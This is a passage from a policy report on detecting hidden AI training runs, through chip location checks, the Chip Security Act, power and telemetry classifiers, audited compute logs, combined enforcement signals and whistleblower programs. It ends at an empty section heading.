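An electronic check could show where a chip was after delivery. The best-developed method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures the time the exchange took.
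4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance.

The random number prevents the owner from sending a recorded answer, and the signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. If a server in Denver gets a valid answer in four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance is probably under 400 kilometers.

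A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't speed it up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip is far away, but a fast one limits how far away it can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes an expert who says that officials can "rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. Each server's measurement gives a circle that the chip must be inside, and using more servers narrows the chip's location to the area where all the circles overlap.

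For export controls, the overlap doesn't have to be small. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles with a dozen or more servers, which it considers enough to identify the country almost every time. Georgetown University's research center CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Building the network looks manageable, since AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research showing good worldwide accuracy with fewer than 500 servers.

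Under a state monopoly, the chips would already be in the right country, and the agency would want to know which building they were in. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 1,260 square miles, and in Northern Virginia it would contain many data centers. An owner could move 2,900 H100s from a registered site to a secret one across town without any visible change. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the related objection that a chip's location means little unless officials know who controls the chip. To use the article's example, a chip in Singapore could show the same signal delay whether it served an American company's regional customers or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

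Rough locations could still help a domestic search when combined with other evidence. If a firm registered its chips in Ohio but they responded from Texas, an agency would have a reason to ask questions and a small area to search for cooling equipment and power connections. However, a firm planning a forbidden run would more likely keep its chips offline, where they couldn't respond.

If the law requires every chip to check in, a missed check-in is evidence of a possible violation, but lawful chips also miss check-ins during repairs, moves and network faults. If a registry covered 10 million chips and 0.1% missed their check-ins on a typical day, 10,000 chips would be silent, more than three times the number needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. An agency would have to look for large groups of chips with the same owner that stayed silent for weeks. It would also have to accept inspections instead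 of signals from sites that have good security reasons to be offline.

A capable violator could also extract a chip's secret key and install it in another device at the declared address. That device would then respond in place of the missing chip. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A firm would have to repeat the extraction thousands of times, or find a flaw that worked on every chip of one model, and in the United States it would need engineers willing to commit another crime.

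### Which chips can answer

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. AI Frontiers quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could add it to existing chips with a firmware update without much work. An update would bring honest owners' older chips into the system, but the owner of a hidden cluster would not install it.

Nvidia already offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which relies on software that customers install on their servers. Nvidia says it supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service provides what Nvidia calls attestation, signed proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered, only for the two newer generations. Given the H100 demonstration, this limit seems to come from the service rather than the older hardware. Google's and Amazon's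 own chips would need a separate system.

The Fleet Intelligence service covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no total for calculating the share of Nvidia's chips covered. The service also collects readings on what the chips are doing, which are useful for telling training from other work.

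### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. According to CSIS, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a later version to the House's annual defense bill. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced data-center chip that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo.

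A company would not necessarily have to use electronic checks. Huizenga's text allows four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company or another reliable organization that it can account for every chip, with additional proof of continuous control from American companies;
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server;
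- any other method that Commerce finds gives significant confidence.

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also record the location and current end user of each covered chip and require companies to supply that information, which would in effect create a registry of exported chips.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act value its flexibility. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the Act lets companies choose a suitable method while Commerce keeps the power to require a second one. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says on-site audits would solve the problem of data centers kept offline. But with only one inventory a year, a firm could remove its chips after the count, complete a 100-day training run and put them back before the next count. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security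 Act* (Rehman 2026), a critique of the March committee draft by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, so a domestic law would need to provide for inspections at short notice.

The political fight has included a dispute over whether the electronic method would work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm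 his account. Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds a few weeks later makes his account more believable.

Nvidia's main public objection is that a mechanism that reports to an outside party gives attackers another way into the chip, and if it could also disable the chip, they might learn to do that too. The company's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act explicitly forbids such mechanisms. That is somewhat stronger than Huizenga's text, which says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. That wording limits what the Act compels but doesn't clearly prohibit a company from installing a kill switch.

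The signal-delay method doesn't require the ability to switch chips off, so most of the kill-switch objection doesn't apply to it. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's own monitoring software can't disable chips either. There is still a risk to secret keys and firmware, though. An agency enforcing a monopoly would also have a reason to ask for a kill switch, to stop a forbidden run before it finished.

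The Act is now likely to become law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defense bill already contained it, and that the administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, had agreed to attach it to the final bill. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

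### What a domestic registry would add

Even if the Act passes, it will not help much with a search inside the United States. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the country. Prosecutors can investigate a particular company under other laws, but a standing record of every American owner's chips would need a new statute.

That statute could make both parties report each sale or large lease, so that neither could falsify the record alone. The statute would also need rules for scrapped chips. If a company with 100,000 chips could write off 3% a year without proof, it could accumulate enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP in twelve months.

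Honest mistakes would cause false leads here too. In a registry of 10 million chips, an error rate of 0.5% would produce 50,000 wrong entries, enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP if they were really missing. Most of the errors would be scattered among many owners, and an agency could write to those owners instead of sending inspectors. A group of 2,900 missing chips at one company would justify an inspection. A violator could again avoid notice by dividing the chips among companies with different nominal owners.

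Physical audits would be cheap in comparison. Suppose a company declared 100,000 chips at one site and secretly moved 2,900 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asked to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector would have to choose the numbers on the spot and read each one from the chip itself, since a label on a server is easy to copy.

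Such an audit tests only what the owner has declared. For chips bought before the registry began, the agency could compare declarations with the sales records of Nvidia, server makers and resellers, but it would have to do so before those companies discarded the records.

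## Can training be told apart from other work in a known data center?

Random audits can confirm that a company's chips are where it says they are, but they don't show what the chips are computing. A company that serves a popular chatbot from 145,000 H100s could register its site, pass every audit, and still use a fifth of those chips for a forbidden run. To detect that run, an agency would need either a physical sign that distinguishes training from inference or a trustworthy record of what each chip did.

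### Why training has a rhythm

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of data through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. In the backward pass, they calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Then they exchange results and update the parameters. Each chip has processed different data, so in a conventional run none of them can start the next step until the exchange is over. The chips draw more power while computing than while exchanging results, and because they all wait for the slowest, their power use rises and falls together.

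*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing takes 55% to 80% of each cycle, after which the chips' power draw falls by about 30%. At a 35-megawatt site whose chips draw 27 megawatts, that would be a swing of about 8 megawatts roughly once a second. Swings of this kind are large enough that grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

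Inference has no shared rhythm across servers. Requests arrive at irregular times, and each server keeps adding new ones to its current batch and dropping those it has finished. Servers answering different customers also don't have to wait for each other, so many of their fluctuations in activity cancel out.

### Following the rhythm with a power meter

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours. The obvious test, looking for a peak at one fixed frequency, can therefore miss runs. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, this test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

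They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes:

1. Cut five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. In each piece, measure the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that piece.
3. Find the path from piece to piece that collects the most strength, with a penalty for each jump to a different frequency.
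4. Declare training if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score is

score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of pieces

where strength is on a logarithmic scale and jumps are in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle a second. Even pure noise has a best path, but a poor one. One simulated inference site scored 0.73, against a threshold of about 0.91.

The tracker found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Utility billing meters are far too slow, so an agency would have to install its own meter on the site's power supply. It wouldn't have to touch the chips.

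A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would set off about three alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues solve this by adding up the evidence from successive windows and raising an alarm only when the total is very unlikely at an innocent site. They aimed to flag no more than 0.1% of innocent sites, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

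They also tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, and the tracker caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 combinations. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the tracker still accumulated enough evidence to catch 44% of those runs within an hour and 87% within a day. More time would have caught few of the other 13%, because the evidence had stopped growing for almost all of them.

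Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. In a small-scale test, the most effective disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result, and another required 267% more. If the lower figure held for a run of 10^26 FLOP, 29,000 H100s would need 193 days instead of 100, and the rental cost would rise from about $140 million to $270 million, which a rich firm might pay. The test model had only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether a frontier model would need a similar increase in computing.

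All the power readings in this study are synthetic. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research on grid stability, which used published measurements. They wrote the model of inference themselves and did not check it against a real site. Companies keep facility-scale measurements private, but Congress could require them to supply power recordings from sites where the type of work is known.

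The tracker also responds to any regular cycle, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues tried five loads that weren't training, including a periodic stream of inference requests and a non-AI program with a similar cycle. Each of three more elaborate detection rules classed all five as training at least 97% of the time. Large batches of lawful inference might look the same, for example when a company tests a new model on thousands of questions. The low false-alarm rates therefore apply only to sites that resemble the simulated one, and an alarm would justify questioning the company but not accusing it.

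The main simulations also don't match the chatbot company, because in them one job uses 90% of the computing power behind the meter. A run that took up half the load was still detectable, but one using a fifth of a busy site would probably be harder to find. An agency could put a meter on each hall instead of one at the entrance, since 29,000 chips on fast links would probably fill most of a hall. Meters inside the site would also help when companies install equipment to smooth their power draw for the grid's benefit, because that equipment could hide the rhythm of training from a meter at the entrance.

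### Readings from individual chips

A chip's own sensors give more detail. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip, running work that included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from these recordings could tell from 30 seconds of readings whether a chip was being used for training, with 98.2% accuracy. When they left out each chip model in turn and tested the program on it, accuracy was at least 99.4%. The readings contain no code, data or model parameters, so collecting them avoids most of the intrusion that worries Lu.

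Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. New disguises often evaded the previous round's classifier, sometimes almost completely. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every case. The hardest test used disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. The improved version caught between 43% and 87% of those when it had been trained on other disguises but not the one being tested. An agency would have to keep its classifier secret and keep updating it, as banks do with fraud detection.

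The classifier did better when several chips worked together, as they would in a large run. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training even when it hadn't seen that disguise before. But the largest test used eight chips in one server, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 3,600 such servers. The tests also covered only Nvidia chips and left out serving many users at once, which is most of what a chatbot company does.

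The readings are useful only if they are genuine. A cloud customer usually can't alter what the host's monitoring software receives, so an honest cloud company could use this method now. An owner that trains on its own chips controls all the software and could supply false readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant sensors, cryptographically signed readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can attest that its newer chips are genuine, which helps but doesn't guarantee that all their readings reach the agency unaltered.

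An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The parameter update was the easiest part of training to recognize, because the chip briefly draws less power during it.

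Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training. Their improved classifier detected at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises, when trained without examples of the disguise being tested. It detected 48% to 88% of cases for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the parameter update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. With a 69% reduction, a 100-day run would take more than 320 days.

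An agency could put probes on a random sample of the 145,000 chips, as in an audit, instead of on all of them. If 2,900 of the chips were doing a forbidden run, 150 randomly placed probes would have a 95% chance of covering at least one of them. The inspectors would have to be able to move the probes without notice, since the owner could see where they were.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different use of the same kind of probe. Inspectors first record the chip's supply current while it does the work its owner has declared. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that recording, so it needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden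 among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 150 probes would produce about 17 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to ignore brief ones. The chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, and an undeclared video-processing job would trigger one as surely as a training run would. This method might suit a building that serves one company's chatbot, but a cloud company with thousands of customers could hardly declare every kind of work in advance.

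If the first recording is faulty, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise that recording and later test the monitor by running their own AI training.

Kimpson's recordings also show how closely inference can resemble training. A chatbot first reads the user's prompt, processing many words at once, and then generates its answer a piece at a time. Reading the prompt uses a chip in much the same way as the forward pass in training. Kimpson ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the recordings, and the results show that making a classifier harder to fool can also mean accusing more innocent companies. The classifier hardened against disguise caught all three runs of a difficult type of hidden training, but it also labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The ordinary one mislabeled only 2.4%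 of prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

### How many flags would be real

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Suppose an agency applied their classifier to 1,000 workloads, of which five were hidden training runs. The classifier would almost certainly flag all five, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 995. Only about one in seven of the 35 or so flagged workloads would be a hidden training run.

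In general,

share of flags that are real = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of workloads that are hidden runs. In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, about 97% of flags were correct, but 62% of the recordings were of training. In a country where most companies obeyed the law, *p* would be tiny.

The table shows results for the same 1,000 workloads with different numbers of hidden runs. The last column assumes the agency could reduce false alarms to 0.1% without missing any more runs. This is optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually causes more runs to be missed.

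| Hidden runs among 1,000 workloads | Flags at 3.06% false alarms | Share that are real | Share that are real at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79 | 63% | 98% |
| 5 | 35 | 14% | 83% |
| 1 | 32 | 3% | 50% |

Thirty false leads are tolerable if the next step is a phone call or a request for records, but not if it is a shutdown order. If nearly all of the roughly 950 cloud customers above Seferis and Fist's speed threshold were doing inference or other non-training work, the classifier would still reduce the number of inspections to about 30. Running it again on those 30 might not help much, and a different kind of evidence would be more useful, because a workload that resembles training once will probably do so again.

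Under a state monopoly, much of the training a classifier found would also be legal. If 200 of the 1,000 workloads were small permitted training runs, the classifier would flag about 227, including the five forbidden ones. To tell the forbidden runs from the permitted ones, the agency would have to know how many chips each run used and for how long. Cloud companies already have those figures for their customers, but an owner using its own chips would have to supply them.

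### Reinforcement learning

These methods look for the computation that adjusts a model's parameters. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating and grading the attempts, and generating them is the same kind of computation as answering customers.

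Suppose four-fifths of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run went into generating attempts. Only the other fifth would look like conventional training, so an agency might count only 2 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the run was within the limit. A law would therefore have to include the compute used to generate attempts in the total, and the agency would need a way to link that compute to the model it helped train.

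None of the detection studies tested training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The 446 undisguised training runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded were all conventional training or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). So were the training runs in Kimpson's study and in Gargiulo and Kulp's. The facility-level simulation covers only training in which the chips keep a common rhythm. When the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating parameters, a sensor should still see the updates. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule can recognize an update that takes up about 1% of a five-second recording. But updates may come minutes apart, so the sensor would have to record continuously.

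If one group of chips generates attempts while another updates the model, most of the chips may always appear to be running ordinary inference. Network traffic might reveal the run, because the generating chips need new parameters after every update or every few updates. Each copy of a 500-billion-parameter model would be about a terabyte, and a company serving customers has little reason to replace its model every few minutes. Someone would have to test whether that pattern is recognizable among a large data center's other traffic.

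### Audited computing logs

The alternative to inferring the work from physical signs is to make companies record it and have auditors check the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a simple version, in which cloud companies would report twice a year how many FLOP each customer had used, with billing and usage records as evidence. That schedule is too slow to stop a 100-day run.

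*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much more detailed system for AI companies that agree to slow down. Each company would keep a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses. An entry for research work would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code, the datasets, and links to any jobs the work started. An entry for inference would record the customer or employee, the model, the amount of text, and whether the output was later used in training.

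The company would convert all its chips to a common unit, sort the work into categories and estimate how much capacity was idle. Every two weeks it would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company uses 64% of its computing capacity for research that makes its models more capable and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. Smaller shares go to safety checks and other research.

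A state monopoly would make the sorting easier, because an agency enforcing a size limit would trace all the jobs that contributed to one model and add up their FLOP. Dean and Larsen, by contrast, have to decide which research makes models more capable, which they admit is hard to define. The links between jobs in the logs would help the agency, and the log entry showing whether inference output was used in training would cover reinforcement learning, which a power meter could miss. How far companies could keep these logs confidential is a separate question.

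Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system that no company has tested against determined cheating.

A 6% error also covers more chips at a larger company. At a company with 145,000 H100s, 6% is 8,700 chips, which could complete a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is below a limit of 10^26 but three times the limit in the House bill. At a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI attributes to Google, 6% is 300,000, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time. Part of the error would presumably be small mistakes spread over many projects, but for the largest companies an agency would still need to limit unexplained computing in FLOP as well as by percentage.

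A power meter could help check the logs, though it can't measure computing precisely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy needed for one operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same electricity use can therefore fit very different amounts of work. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, they calculate that power readings alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format.

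If auditors can repeat some of the declared work and measure its power use, and the operator accepts other restrictions, the figure falls to 5.9%. With 145,000 H100s running at full speed for 100 days, that would still allow about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The power meter would be more useful for checking chips that the company reports as idle. Seven percent of 145,000 chips is about 10,000, enough for a run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the company trained on these chips while reporting them as idle, they would draw much more power than idle chips do. An auditor could compare the reported idle time with power readings from their racks.

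## What size of run would escape all the signals together?

The agency needs only one good lead, so a violator has to avoid every check at once. Cloud records, satellite images, electricity records, chip counts and readings from known sites have different blind spots, so together they should catch runs that one alone would miss. How much combining them would help depends on the size of the run and on whether the violator keeps it in one place.

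### A run at one site

The table below covers three runs, each finished in 100 days at a single site. Its entries are rough judgments based on the evidence for each signal, because no government has yet had to find a hidden training run. They apply to an agency that can get the records it needs.

| Signal | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (145,000 H100s, 174 MW) | 10^26 FLOP (29,000 H100s, 35 MW) | 10^25 FLOP (2,900 H100s, 3.5 MW) |
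|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records, if the firm rents its chips | Probably: a $700 million order | Probably, unless several customers split the order | Might: $14 million is an ordinary large account |
| Register of data centers | Would not: a violator stays off it | Would not, for the same reason | Would not, for the same reason |
| Satellite images of a secret site | Probably: long rows of cooling equipment | Probably: well above the 10 MW floor | Would not: cooling looks like a hospital's |
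| Electricity and gas records for a secret site | Probably: few unexplained loads are as large | Might: some factories and mines look similar | Would not: too many similar customers |
| Chip sales and registry | Probably: about 1% of the estimated US stock | Might: 0.2% of the stock | Might, if one owner's chips are missing |
| Audits and readings at a declared site | Might: depends on the owner's total stock | Might: a fifth of a 145,000-chip site | Might: 2% of the same site |
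| Employees and suppliers | Probably: a large workforce and many deliveries | Probably, though perhaps too late | Might: a small team can keep quiet |
| Financial records | Probably: $4.5 billion of chips | Probably: $900 million of chips | Might: some startups spend $90 million openly |

The register would not reveal any of these runs, though it would narrow the search for them.

A firm could hardly hide a site for the largest run. It would probably fail to hide a 10^26 FLOP run that took 100 days, though satellite images might miss a run of that size that took a year. At 10^25 FLOP, the agency would depend almost entirely on chip records, people and money. The boundary for a secret site therefore lies somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

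Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B falls inside that range. It took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, according to figures that Rahman cites. Those chips would draw about 20 megawatts, so a secret copy of the run should be visible from above. A copy that ran at a third of the speed would need under 7 megawatts and might not be visible.

At a declared site, the number of chips the owner has matters more than the size of the run. A company with 145,000 H100s would have to use all of them for the largest run, and its customers would notice when their service stopped. For a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, the same run would take 3% of its chips, which is within the 6% error that Dean and Larsen estimated for audited logs. The largest owners might therefore be able to hide even a frontier run from auditors, though not from the employees who worked on it.

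### A run spread over many sites

Rahman's modeling suggests that a developer could spread a large run across sites below the proposed registration thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The model extrapolates far beyond published experiments, the largest of which used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Rahman thinks the general finding is robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain.

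Satellite images and electricity records are more revealing when each site is large, so splitting a run across many sites weakens both signals. Chip records, staff and spending depend on the size of the whole operation, which grows when a run is scattered because the chips are used less efficiently. Rahman's recommended remedies mostly target the whole operation. He rates a chip registry with location checks and a whistleblower program as highly effective against private violators, and short-notice inspections as moderately effective. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Against a foreign state he rates the registry lower and the whistleblower program much lower, so a domestic agency would be better placed than a treaty inspector. These ratings are his judgments, not measurements.

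A registry helps because the violator would have to acquire more chips than it would need at one site. If it took them from registered stock, many would stop reporting their location, which would alert the agency. The main gap is again unregistered older chips, which a violator could use alongside newer ones.

Splitting a run across more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 50 sites had a 2% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If the sites were so ordinary that each had only a 0.5% chance, it would be 22%. Spreading out therefore protects a violator only if the chance of discovering each site falls faster than the number of sites grows.

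Discovering one site could lead inspectors to the others, since they would find records of deliveries and payments, and staff who knew about other locations. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across all the suspected sites, because the run might continue without the site that inspectors had found. But the run would also continue while they identified the other sites.

### What employees, suppliers and lenders know

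Scher and colleagues point out that building and operating a data center involves AI researchers, site operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Most of them could be useful witnesses without knowing what the chips are computing. A cooling contractor, for example, knows the address and how much heat the equipment has to remove. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site even if the chips came from an unregistered source.

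A run might also involve outsiders after construction, because chips break. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on the Llama run, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours, by Rahman's calculation. At that rate, a 10^26 run would have about 1,400 failures, or 14 a day. Some would need only a restart, but others would need new parts, and a warranty claim usually includes a serial number. A 10^25 run would have about 140 failures, which a violator could handle with a modest stock of spares.

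Large purchases leave financial records with people who have their own reasons to ask questions. A bank that lends against $900 million of chips will want to know where they are, and so will an insurer. A violator could pay cash and go without insurance, but its investors would have to risk losing their whole investment in a fire. It would also have to explain the purchase on its tax return or give up the deduction. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, deducting $900 million would save a profitable company $189 million. Tax returns are confidential, so Congress would have to let the agency see them.

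Splitting the purchases might not help. Rahman compares it to breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit, which money-laundering investigators already know how to detect. The comparison works best for the two larger runs. A company that spends $90 million on chips may simply be a startup that has just raised money, so investigators would need another reason to suspect it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests starting with the people and organizations most likely to attempt a secret project. Investigators could then check financial data for chip rentals and hiring, and interview researchers and those close to them. Few people have trained frontier models, so an agency could reasonably ask where they now work. The paper also proposes sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to a secret project, which could deter the small cloud companies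 most tempted by such a customer. The polygraph tests it suggests are less promising, since scientists have long disputed their accuracy.

### How often insiders report, and how soon

Evidence from business fraud suggests that tips matter a great deal. In a 2026 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 43% of the frauds came to light after a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Accounting Today. However, the study could include only frauds that somebody had discovered.

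Speed is a bigger problem. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, while a training run may last just over three. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of the same study by the accounting firm Porte Brown, says that one-third of the frauds lasted less than six months. Some tips would therefore come in time to stop a run, but many would come after the model was finished.

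*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found a similar delay, based on 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization. In a secret training project, an internal report could warn the people responsible and give them time to move the model.

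Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and fear of it had discouraged more than 40% of them. Beri and Baker therefore recommend legal protection, anonymous reporting and rewards. Their sample includes only successful, well-known whistleblowers, so it can't show how many others kept silent.

The federal government already pays for tips about other offenses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, offers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 cases, or about one rewarded case for every 480 tips if those two people's tips are excluded. This ratio is rough because awards usually follow tips from earlier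 years and some useful tips earn nothing.

The IRS gets fewer whistleblower submissions and pays more awards. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), its whistleblower office received 5,660 submissions and paid 105 awards that year. The awards totaled $123.5 million, on $474.7 million collected with the whistleblowers' help. The IRS (2026) reported in July that the program has helped recover more than $8 billion and paid over $1.4 billion in awards since 2007.

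These results show that insiders can lead the government to violations it might otherwise miss. They don't give a detection rate, because neither agency knows how many violations went unreported. They also show that someone has to sort through a lot of useless tips. The IRS took an average of 14 days to process each new submission before any investigation, which would be about a seventh of a 100-day run.

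These programs would also need to change how they pay. The IRS generally has to wait several years to pay a whistleblower, because the taxpayer must first run out of appeals. An employee who expects to lose a job next week may want money sooner. A share of the penalty could also be worth little if the violator had spent all its money on chips, though the government could sell the chips. At their purchase price, 10% of the chips for a 10^25 run would be worth $9 million.

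Congress has started to apply the SEC's approach to AI hardware. Rahman reports that the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2026. The bill would reward tips about illegal chip exports and let people submit them anonymously. Rahman proposes a similar program for unauthorized training runs.

A large workforce doesn't guarantee that a secret will reach the right person. The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Yet most Americans first heard of the bomb when the government used it. The project employed well over 100,000 people, and wartime censorship helped keep it secret. A private firm would have fewer employees and no censorship, and a government agency would be offering the firm's employees money to talk.

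### Adding the chances together

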